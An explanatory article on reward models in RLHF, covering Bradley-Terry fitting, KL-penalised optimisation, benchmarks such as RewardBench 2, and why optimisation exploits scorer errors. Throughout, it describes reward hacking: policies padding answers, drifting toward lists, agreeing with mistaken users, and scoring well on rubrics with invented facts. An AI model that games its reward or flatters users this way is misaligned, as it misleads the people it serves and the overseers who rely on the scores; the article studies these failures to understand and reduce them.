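# Why reward models fail on unfamiliar outputs, and what happens when the policy is far more capable than its reward model

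## What is a reward model, and how is it used to train a language model?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that estimates how good a person would find another model's output and expresses that estimate as a number. Language model developers use reward models because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer or a good summary, and paying people to rate every output in a training run would cost too much. Tens of thousands of human judgments are enough to fit a reward model, which then scores outputs automatically.

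Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the policy is a probability distribution over possible outputs, and training shifts probability towards outputs with high scores. But the scores are only estimates of quality. The reward model learned to score from one range of outputs, and training moves the policy towards other outputs, where a high score may be a mistake. Researchers have to measure how much quality is lost this way. They disagree about whether the loss grows when the policy is much larger or more capable than the reward model, and experiments have given conflicting results.

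The standard way to train a language model with a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: train a language model to follow users' requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. The language model before the last step is called the base policy, or reference policy.

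### From a human choice to a score

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes an early application, summarising Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for advice before his first date, a bicycle trip to the beach. A model trained only to imitate human-written summaries wrote that he was going to the beach with a girl he had met a few days earlier and wanted to know what to bring and do. Another model, trained on human feedback, also mentioned the cycling, that it was his first date and that he was nervous. Suppose a labeler reads the post and both summaries and picks the second. The record of that choice contains the prompt, the preferred output and the rejected output, but no grade or reason.

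Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduce a comparison in which one model named Jacob Zuma as South Africa's president and another named Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that political positions change and that the user should check. The labeler preferred the second answer, which was correct but also longer and more cautious. Because the comparison doesn't record the labeler's reason, a reward model fitted to this pair alone could credit any of these features.

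To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model, remove the final layer, which produces next-word predictions, and attach a layer that produces a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an output y. They fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. For two outputs a and b to the same prompt:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

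The function σ converts a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The loss on one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the labeler's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.31 if the second beach summary leads by 1 and 1.31 if it trails by 1. When it trails, the next update raises its score relative to the other. Fitting minimises the average loss over all comparisons. Pairs that the reward model already orders correctly by a wide margin have almost no further effect.

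This calculation depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes neither the probability nor the loss. Since both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt, the comparisons provide information only about score differences within a prompt. A score of 4 for one post's summary and 2 for another's is no evidence that the first summary is better, and the highest-scoring of several outputs may still be bad. Developers set the overall level of the scores by convention. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) shifted all scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero.

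Ouyang and colleagues also collected comparisons more efficiently than one pair at a time, by having labelers rank four to nine outputs per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The labels were noisy, and any two of the training labelers agreed on about 73% of comparisons. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other labelers 69.6% of the time. Reward models with this accuracy may therefore be close to the limit set by human disagreement.

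The Bradley-Terry formula can represent noisy preferences because it yields probabilities, but it cannot represent circular ones. If people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, assigning each a single number cannot reproduce the pattern. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) starts from this limitation.

### Reinforcement learning and best-of-n

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) names two usual ways of optimising a reward model's score, one of which is reinforcement learning. The policy generates an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make outputs with better-than-expected scores more likely. Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. both used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits the size of each adjustment.

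Left at that, the policy could move to any kind of text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy. In the version of Stiennon and colleagues, the reward for one output is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability of the output under the current policy, π_ref(y|x) is its probability under the base policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm in this formula is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

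KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

KL divergence measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable the optimised policy's typical outputs have become than they were under the base policy. Suppose that after training, the policy produces only outputs that together made up 1% of the base policy's samples, and keeps their relative proportions. Each is now 100 times as probable as before, so the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). The divergence is zero only if the two policies are identical. It increases a lot when the optimised policy gives probability to text that the base policy almost never produced, but only a little when it stops producing some of the base policy's usual outputs.

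Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single way of writing and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

The penalised problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives. The best policy for a given reward model is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The arbitrary level of Bradley-Terry scores doesn't affect this expression, because a constant added to every score for one prompt cancels when the probabilities are normalized to sum to one. An error in a single output's score does change the probabilities. With β at 0.5, an output scored 1 too high becomes about 7.4 times too probable relative to correctly scored outputs for the same prompt.

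Best-of-n dispenses with training the policy. A developer draws n outputs from it, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. The parameters stay as they were, and the cost falls at the time of use. (Some papers also call this rejection sampling, a name that Lambert reserves for a related method in which developers fine-tune the model on the winning outputs.)

Best-of-n also changes the distribution of outputs, so it has a KL divergence from the base policy. If no two outputs receive the same score, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Reinforcement learning typically produces a much larger divergence. The same KL divergence therefore represents different amounts of optimisation in the two methods, which matters when experiments plot quality against KL divergence.

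### Proxy reward, true reward and the gap between them

The proxy reward is the score that training raises, and the true reward is the quality that the score is supposed to measure. For the Reddit summaries, the proxy reward is the reward model's score, and the true reward is how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who reads only the summary.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls a proxy reward misspecified when it ranks outputs differently from the true reward. It also defines a "proxy gap" as the difference between the two rewards. For a reward model trained on comparisons, the ranking definition is safer, because subtraction requires both rewards to be on the same scale and the Bradley-Terry loss does not ensure this.

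The true reward is hard to observe, so many experiments replace it with a larger "gold" reward model. For instance, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to generate the preferences, and fitted proxy reward models starting from language models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. This makes the true reward easy to compute at every stage, but the results apply to human judgment only as far as the gold model resembles it.

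Distribution shift is a difference between the outputs a reward model was trained on and those it later scores. For example, a reward model trained on short summaries faces a shift once the policy begins to write long ones. The usual training procedure creates some shift. Most of the comparisons Ouyang and colleagues collected were between outputs from policies that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, but the reward model had to score outputs from policies that were going through it.

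Overoptimisation occurs when further optimisation keeps raising the proxy reward while the true reward falls. Stiennon and colleagues observed this when they optimised a summariser hard. Its scores kept climbing while readers liked its summaries less and less. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimised policy can score well on new prompts too, but the score no longer reflects what people wanted.

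The capacity gap is the amount by which a policy exceeds its reward model in size, knowledge, training or computation per answer. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters but used only 6-billion-parameter reward models, so the largest policy was about 29 times the size of its reward model. They chose the smaller size to save computation and because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. Stiennon and colleagues instead kept the policy and reward model the same size. Parameter counts capture only part of the gap, because a policy that works through a problem at length before answering may outdo a reward model of equal size that reads the answer once.

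### Language models as judges

In 2025 and 2026, the scorer is often a general-purpose language model with written instructions on how to judge, partly because this is cheaper than using human judges. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more, and a frontier model's judgment less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data have high noise and low bias, while AI-generated data have low noise and high bias. Bias is the bigger problem for optimisation because it consistently pushes training towards the wrong thing, whereas random errors tend to average out over many comparisons.

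A rubric makes the judge's task more specific. It is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight, and a language model, the rubric verifier, marks each criterion as met or not. The reward in its simplest form is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = Σ_k w_k g_k / Σ_k w_k

where w_k is the weight of criterion k and g_k is 1 if the verifier marks it as met and 0 otherwise. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls this explicit aggregation and compares it with an implicit kind, in which the judge reads the whole list and returns one overall score. Many rubrics also have criteria for faults. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give credit when a response avoids such a fault. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a version that subtracts the weight when the fault is present.

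Lambert gives a rubric for a request from a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Its ten criteria include requirements that the answer list exactly five artifacts, that each come from a different culture and period, and that the tone convey intrigue. Some of these can be checked almost mechanically. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses fixed code to check criteria with a definite target, such as an option letter or a time, and uses a language model only for those that require understanding the text.

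For the rest, the reward is still a learned proxy, because a trained model gives the marks and often another model wrote the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several verifiers with the majority vote of three frontier models. On science questions, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 75.8% of criteria. It wrongly gave credit on 19.8% and wrongly withheld it on 4.4%, so its errors mostly favoured the policy. The much stronger GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1%. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes rubric rewards as less prone to overoptimisation than a single holistic score. That comparison may well be right, but rubric rewards can still contain a good deal of error when the verifier is weak.

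### A wrong scorer and a wrong rule

A proxy can fail because the scorer makes mistakes, or because the rule it applies leaves out something important. ROUGE, an automatic measure of how far a summary's wording overlaps with that of a human-written one, can fail only in the second way, because software computes it without error and it has no learned component to exploit. Stiennon and colleagues nevertheless found that optimising ROUGE stopped improving summaries sooner, and at a lower level of quality, than optimising their reward model. Tests that check a program's output are the same kind of proxy.

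A rubric reward can suffer from verifier mistakes and from poorly chosen criteria or weights at the same time. In the museum example, if the answer lists four artifacts and the verifier marks the "exactly five" criterion as met, the verifier is at fault, and a better one would correct the reward. Suppose instead that the answer describes five artifacts that never existed. Only one of the ten criteria mentions accuracy, so with equal weights, an answer that met the other nine would score 0.9 even if the verifier made no mistakes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this compensation, meaning that points for easy criteria make up for failure on a critical one. A better verifier would not fix this, because the problem is in the criteria and their weights.

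Mahmoud and colleagues measure verifier failure and rubric defects separately. They isolate verifier failure by having the training verifier and the stronger panel mark the same responses against the same rubric. To find rubric defects, they compare the verdicts of strong judges who use the rubric with those of strong judges who assess overall quality without it. A capacity gap between policy and scorer is most directly relevant to verifier failure. If an experiment reports only a fall in true reward, we can't tell whether a more capable scorer would have prevented it.

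## Why does a reward model that fits its data misjudge unfamiliar outputs?

A reward model can order almost every pair in its training data correctly and still score new kinds of output badly. The comparisons constrain its scores only for outputs like those labelers saw. For other outputs the model has to extrapolate, and many different extrapolations fit the same comparisons. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't solve this, because all of these extrapolations would fit them too.

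### An example with length and quality

Suppose a prompt calls for an answer that makes three points. The training data contain answers with one, two and three points, which are 100, 200 and 300 words long. Labelers tend to prefer the fuller answers. Let p be the number of points in an answer and h its length in hundreds of words. In every training answer, p = h.

Now consider scoring functions of the form

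r(p, h) = a·p + (1 − a)·h

On the training answers this equals p, whatever the value of a, so every a gives the same scores, Bradley-Terry probabilities and loss. Held-out comparisons of the same kind can't distinguish between values of a either.

During optimisation, the policy then writes a 1,000-word answer that makes the three points and fills the rest with padding. Its score is 3a + 10(1 − a), or 10 − 7a:

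| Value of a | What the function rewards | Score of 300-word answer | Score of padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Length only | 3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | Points and length equally | 3 | 6.5 |
| 1 | Points only | 3 | 3 |
| 1.25 | Points, with a penalty for length | 3 | 1.25 |

If readers dislike padding, their real preferences might correspond to a = 1.25, and they would choose the 300-word answer about 85% of the time. A reward model with a = 0 scores the padded answer 7 points higher and predicts that readers would choose it more than 99.9% of the time, although no labeler saw an answer like it.

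Comparisons between padded and concise answers that make the same three points would rule out the low values of a. In real data, length and quality are only partly correlated, so ordinary comparisons give some information about each, but they give less when the correlation is stronger.

Liu, Shi and Sun state that, in general, when a reward model computes a weighted sum of features, pairwise data can identify only the directions of the weight vector that affect score differences. In the example, moving weight from points to length changes no score difference between training answers. A language model supplies thousands of features (4,096 for LLaMA 7B), so the data may determine many directions poorly even if it leaves none completely undetermined.

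*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the result by splitting the reward into a true part q and a spurious part s:

r(x, y) = α q(x, y) + (1 − α) s(x, y)

As long as q and s rise together, r predicts q well. If their relationship changes between the preference data and deployment, optimising r can move probability towards outputs with high s and low q. In a small example from the paper, RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive in training.

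### Twenty-five reward models with the same accuracy

If several scoring functions fit the comparisons, something else must determine which one a training run learns. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), using a different seed for each model to set its initial parameters and sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same data, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

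These reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary held-out data. On Reddit summaries, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. On replies by a helpful assistant, they averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

The differences became apparent under optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to pick the best of n outputs and had the others score its pick. Reward models with a different pretraining seed gave these picks significantly lower scores than the selecting model did, and the difference persisted at larger sizes. On both tasks, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different outputs out of 16 more than half the time. That disagreement alone could be harmless, since several of the 16 may be about equally good, but the lower scores are harder to dismiss. When the researchers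 trained a summariser with reinforcement learning, the reward models' rankings of its outputs also grew less alike, especially with a weak KL penalty.

All 25 reward models for a task had the same fine-tuning data, so the data can't explain why they diverged. Pretraining seeds affected this divergence more than fine-tuning seeds did, which suggests that how a reward model extrapolates depends heavily on features the language model learned during pretraining. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) argues that machine learning models in general can fit the same data while relying on different patterns, and that scaling up data and architectures is often not enough to make models robust without some knowledge of the task.

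### Shortcut features

When reward models disagree about an output, at least one of them is wrong, but they can also all be wrong when they agree, because they may rely on the same shortcut, a feature that is associated with high scores but isn't what labelers valued. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for shortcuts by training policies against individual reward models and against the average score of five, then comparing the policies' outputs with the preference data.

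The summariser's outputs doubled in length when it was optimised against the average of five reward models, although preferred summaries in the preference data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. The longest passage that a summary shared with its source post also doubled in length, again from a slight tendency in the data. About half of the assistant's replies ended up as lists, although lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies in the data. The reward models therefore can't simply have learned a correlation between lists and preference. They may have extrapolated from some related quality, such as clear organisation.

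A third task rewarded summaries for being consistent with a news article. The outputs became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a summary that says less is less likely to contradict the article. So the shortcut a reward model learns depends on what happens to go with high scores in a particular task, and it isn't always a preference for longer outputs.

Agreement with the user can become a shortcut in the same way. Suppose users often state opinions in their prompts, and those opinions are usually right. Answers that agree with the user will then usually be better, and the comparisons won't show whether labelers valued agreement or accuracy. A reward model that gives higher scores for agreement will make few mistakes on this data, but it will favour the wrong answer whenever a user is mistaken.

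### Label noise, gaps in the data and limited capacity

With enough data, random labeling mistakes shrink the gaps between scores but don't reverse their order. Suppose labelers would choose a over b 95% of the time, but one label in five is flipped at random. The recorded share for a is then 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77%. The fitted score gap between a and b shrinks from 2.9 to 1.2, but a stays ahead.

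With limited data, a flexible reward model can learn accidental patterns in mislabelled pairs. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found that noisy preferences made poor generalisation worse. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), Hou, Du and colleagues found that a policy trained with a 9-billion-parameter reward model did better on AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, than one trained with a 32-billion-parameter reward model. They suggested overfitting to noise as the reason but did not test this explanation, and the larger reward model was better on reasoning tasks.

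Gaps in the data can make a reward model misjudge outputs even when the dataset is large. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) fitted reward models to two collections of comparisons, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The model fitted to the Tulu mix, which had 270,000 comparisons, scored 74.3% on a test of factual accuracy and 71.3% on a test of whether answers stay on topic. The model fitted to the Skywork data, which had only 80,000, scored 62.9% and 93.7% on the same tests. A model fitted to both collections scored 73.3% and 88.9%, close to the better result on each test.

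Hou and colleagues found something similar in mathematics. For a training set of a given size, a reward model improved more when the examples covered more questions than when they included more solutions to each question.

A reward model may also have too little capacity to represent the distinction that matters, even with ideal data. The clearest evidence concerns value models, a related kind of scorer that reads a partial answer and estimates the policy's chance of finishing it correctly. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained value models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to output a number after a single pass over the text, using ten different seeds at each size. The average error was about the same at every size but varied sharply between seeds.

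Shan and colleagues offer a reason from complexity theory. In one pass, a transformer performs a fixed number of layers of computation, however long the problem is. Theorists have shown that, under standard assumptions about numerical precision, this limits it to TC⁰, roughly the problems that a fixed number of parallel steps can solve. Some value functions are as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time, a class that most theorists believe is larger than TC⁰. Making the model bigger does not remove this limit at any practical scale. A model that writes out its reasoning before giving a score gets additional steps, and value models built that way improved more reliably with size.

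This applies to reward models only by analogy. A value model's task is harder because it must predict what the policy will do next, and the hardness result relies on specially constructed problems. Still, checking a long derivation also takes many dependent steps, so a reward model that reads it once may have the same limit.

Larger reward models do score higher on broader tests. With the same training data, Malik and colleagues' reward model based on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 76.1% and the 8B version 72.8%. But one based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat the 70B model on mathematics, 71.6% to 69.9%, so the underlying model's existing knowledge also matters. Unlimited capacity wouldn't solve the length example either, because a reward model that counted the points perfectly would still have no evidence about the value of *a*.

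### The reward-model generalisation gap

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines a reward model's generalisation gap by comparing how well it predicts preferences under two distributions: the one that produced its training comparisons and that of the optimised policy. As a difference in error, this is

gap = E_(π_θ)[ℓ(r)] − E_(π_train)[ℓ(r)]

where ℓ(r) is the reward model's loss on a comparison, π_θ is the optimised policy and π_train is the source of the training outputs.

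In the length example, the length-only reward model has an expected loss of 0.58 on training answers that differ by one point, the lowest any model could achieve given how noisy the choices are. On comparisons between the concise answer and the padded one, its expected loss is 5.96, a gap of about 5.4. A reward model with a = 1.25 would have a loss of only 0.42 on these new comparisons, so they are not harder in themselves.

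This kind of gap depends on the policy, unlike ordinary overfitting, so the same reward model can have a small gap for one policy and a large gap for another. The gap also changes as the policy is trained. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification* describes learned rewards that looked very close to the true reward on the training distribution, but reinforcement learning pushed the policy into regions where they were falsely high. The next section explains why optimisation does this.

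Measuring the gap directly requires new human judgments of the optimised policy's outputs, so researchers have mostly used substitutes, such as another model's outputs or altered versions of existing ones.

### Other models' outputs and rewritten text

Hou and colleagues ran an early test of the first kind in 2024, which they report in an appendix. They trained reward models on outputs from the GLM family of language models, then used them for best-of-n on outputs from GLM4-9B-chat and from Llama3-8B-Instruct, which belongs to a different family. The tasks covered mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. In most cases a larger n improved the results for both policies, so the reward models transferred fairly well. The exceptions were in science and programming, where drawing more outputs sometimes made the selected one worse.

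Hou and colleagues trained process reward models, which score each step of a solution, using step-level labels only for mathematics. On mathematics, these models generally beat reward models that score only the final result. On science questions, the 9-billion-parameter version did badly with both policies, so its failure had more to do with the task than the policy. The result is encouraging for transfer between model families, but it is limited because the answers could mostly be checked as right or wrong and best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged.

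Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, instead changed the text of *RewardBench* (2024), a widely used collection of chat, reasoning and safety prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They applied 28 transformations that should not change which answer is better. Some were natural, such as paraphrases and typing errors. Others were artificial, such as adding ten quotation marks on each side of the text, or a comment reading "bad" after every line of the correct program.

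Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models on transformed inputs. All ten lost accuracy, and on some transformations they did worse than chance. In the mathematics problems, every correct answer happened to present its result in a box, while every wrong answer presented it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could lower accuracy from above 95% to 73%, so the reward models had evidently been relying partly on format. The most accurate of the seven conventional reward models also lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

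Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model of their own in the standard way and reported its accuracy by category:

| Category | Original text | Transformed text | Average loss, all transformations | Loss from paraphrasing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 points | 6.6 points |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 points | 11.8 points |
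| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 points | 4.9 points |

The paraphrasing column is probably the better guide to everyday use, because few policies will start putting quotation marks around their answers. Its losses of 5 to 12 points are still substantial for changes that preserve the meaning. The larger losses show that a reward model can give high scores for features unrelated to quality, and a policy may find such features during optimisation without anyone designing them. Training the reward model to give paraphrases similar scores reduced the average loss in every category, including on transformations it had not been trained on.

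### RewardBench 2 and the origin of the policy

By 2025, leading reward models scored above 95% on RewardBench, which left little room to tell them apart. Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be harder. Its 1,865 prompts cover six areas: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. About 70% of the prompts came from real users and had not appeared in earlier tests. In most areas the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% when there are only two answers.

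Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The best reward model in the 2025 paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without a particular letter. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, averaged 79.5%. It was better than the Skywork model at mathematics (89.8% against 77.6%) and worse at recognising off-topic answers (80.5% against 98.4%). A model's average can therefore hide poor accuracy on the kind of output a policy produces.

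Malik and colleagues tested whether these scores are useful by running best-of-16 with 113 reward models on outputs from one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. The selected outputs' average performance on seven standard tests had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores. Benchmark accuracy is therefore a good guide to how well a reward model chooses among a policy's existing outputs.

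A reward model's RewardBench 2 score was a much weaker guide to its performance in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the same policy with PPO against 17 different reward models. The policy initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests, while a comparison model trained directly on the preference data, without a separate reward model, reached 60.3. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to roughly that level, as long as they had been built from the same line of models as the policy. Reward models from a different line produced significantly worse results, even though some of them had the highest benchmark scores. Performance also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from the prompts used in PPO.

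The difference in origin was fairly small. The mismatched reward models came from Llama 3.1 Instruct, and Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both started from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues did not try a policy and reward model from separate families in PPO, because models that divide text into different units are complicated to combine. Their result is strong evidence that a reward model's usefulness depends on the policy, but it doesn't show how much more usefulness is lost as the two become less related.

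A reward model's base model may also contribute to its misjudgments. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. The effect was statistically significant and remained when the researchers compared reward models with the same training data.

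### Does held-out accuracy predict usefulness in training?

A reward model can also be a poor trainer without ranking anything wrongly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, separate two properties. Accuracy is the share of output pairs that the reward model puts in the right order. Reward variance is how widely its scores spread over the outputs that the current policy is likely to produce:

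Var(r) = E_(y∼π)[(r(x, y) − E_(y′∼π)[r(x, y′)])²]

A reward model can rank all the likely outputs correctly while giving them nearly the same score. But reinforcement learning relies on the differences between scores, so the policy gets almost no training signal. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to Var(r)^(−1/3), where Var(r) is the variance of the scores. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower bound is ten times higher. The bound applies to raising the true reward as well as the reward model's score.

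They also proved that training on a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily more slowly than training on one that gets almost every pair wrong. For example, a reward model might give the best of 100 possible outputs a very high score and exactly reverse the correct order of the other 99. It ranks only 99 of the 4,950 pairs correctly, or 2%, yet training on it quickly moves the policy to the best output.

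A third result may bear on the Tulu experiments. The same reward model can give widely different scores to one policy's likely outputs and nearly equal scores to another's, so the best reward model depends on the policy. A reward model from the wrong line might therefore fail because it misranks the policy's outputs, because it barely distinguishes them, or both. We cannot tell which from Malik and colleagues' scores.

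The proofs assume exact gradients, and the results that compare reward models also assume that each output's probability can be adjusted separately, which is not true of a language model. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the conclusions. In some of these, a proxy with higher variance trained a better policy than the ground-truth reward did. However, these findings concern how quickly a policy improves. A reward model with high variance and low accuracy can also move a policy quickly towards bad outputs, and accuracy protects against this.

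Razin and colleagues point out that benchmarks measure a reward model's accuracy on fixed outputs from other models, while reinforcement learning applies the reward model only to what the current policy writes. Benchmark accuracy may therefore be misleading about how accurately the reward model judges the policy's outputs.

Benchmark scores can also become less informative once developers compete on them. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies after RLHF. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two RewardBench versions agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own, which may mean that some developers had tuned their models to the first version.

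Held-out accuracy is therefore useful for rejecting bad reward models and for choosing one for best-of-n. Among reasonably good reward models, it is weak evidence of which will train the best policy. A developer who uses the top model on a leaderboard may do worse than with a lower-scoring one from the same model lineage as the policy. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the top model's training recipe to one's own base model instead.

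### Reward models in 2026

RewardBench 2 was still in use in 2026, including for testing language models that act as judges. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the questions with several good answers, uses 500 of the remaining cases to develop written guidance for judges, and tests the judges on the other 1,263. This is a fair test of whether the guidance works on new cases of the same kind, but it doesn't measure what happens when a policy trains against the judge.

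Scorers that reason before giving a number improve on one-pass scorers for problems that take many steps to check. Shan and colleagues found that their reasoning value model also generalised better to unfamiliar problems than a one-pass model did. However, even a model as capable as GPT-5 estimated a smaller policy's chances of success poorly when it had too little information about that policy.

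Conventional reward models built on recent language models still extrapolate in ways that their training data do not determine. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (October 2026) reports on reward models fitted to 1,000 pairs of advice in which the harmful answer was marked as better. These reward models then favoured harmful answers to unrelated general questions, while those fitted to a harmless control set did not. "Harmful advice is better" and "harmful answers are better" both fit the 1,000 pairs, and the reward models had learned something closer to the second. When the researchers fine-tuned the underlying language models on the same pairs, the preference for harmful answers was much weaker.

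## How does optimisation find the reward model's errors?

Optimisation makes high-scoring outputs more probable, whether they score highly because they are good or because the reward model overrates them. An error that affects very few of the base policy's outputs can therefore affect most of the optimised policy's. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that repeatedly favouring high scores is enough to concentrate probability on overrated outputs, so the policy doesn't have to recognise the error.

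### The optimum of KL-penalised training

For a single prompt, let π₀ be the base policy, r̂(y) the proxy reward of output y and r(y) its true reward. KL-penalised training looks for the policy π that maximises

E_π[r̂(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The solution, which appeared earlier without its derivation, is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π₀(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β)

To see why, take logarithms of the formula for π* and rearrange, which gives r̂(y) = β log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the terms in π₀ and leaves

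E_π[r̂(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, so the objective is highest when the last KL divergence is zero, which happens only at π = π*.

Statisticians call π* an exponential tilt of π₀, a form much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through statistical physics, where it is the Boltzmann distribution, and control theory, and notes that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior and exp(r̂(y)/β) as the strength of the evidence for an output.

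Now write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, r̂(y) = r(y) + e(y). The optimum becomes

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) · exp(e(y)/β)

Without the last factor, this is the policy that training on the true reward would produce. Before normalisation, the error e(y) multiplies each output's probability by exp(e(y)/β), so its effect grows exponentially with its size.

If the reward model overrates an output that the base policy gives 0.1% of the time, optimisation can raise that output's probability to nearly 100%, whereas underrating it can lower the probability by at most 0.1 percentage points.

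### A flawed output that the base policy rarely gives

Suppose the base policy gives a flawed output 0.1% of the time. Its true reward is −1, but the reward model gives it +5. All other outputs score 0 on both measures. The tilting formula multiplies the odds of a flawed output by exp(5/β):

| β | Share of flawed outputs | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
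| Base policy | 0.1% | 0.005 | −0.001 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 12.9% | 0.65 | −0.13 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 95.7% | 4.78 | −0.96 | 6.43 |

Halving β from 1 to 0.5 squares the multiplier, from 148 to about 22,000. In the Bayesian reading, the prior odds against a flawed output are 999 to 1, or 6.9 as a natural log. The evidence in its favour, on the same log scale, is 5/β, which is 5 at β = 1 and 10 at β = 0.5. Flawed outputs become the majority once 5/β exceeds 6.9, which happens when β falls below about 0.72.

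In practice, training only approximates π*, because it can reinforce a flawed output only after the policy has sampled it. If a run draws 10,000 outputs for this prompt from the base policy, about ten will be flawed. Their scores are far above average, so the update makes them more likely and the next batch contains more of them. A flaw with a base probability of one in a billion might never appear.

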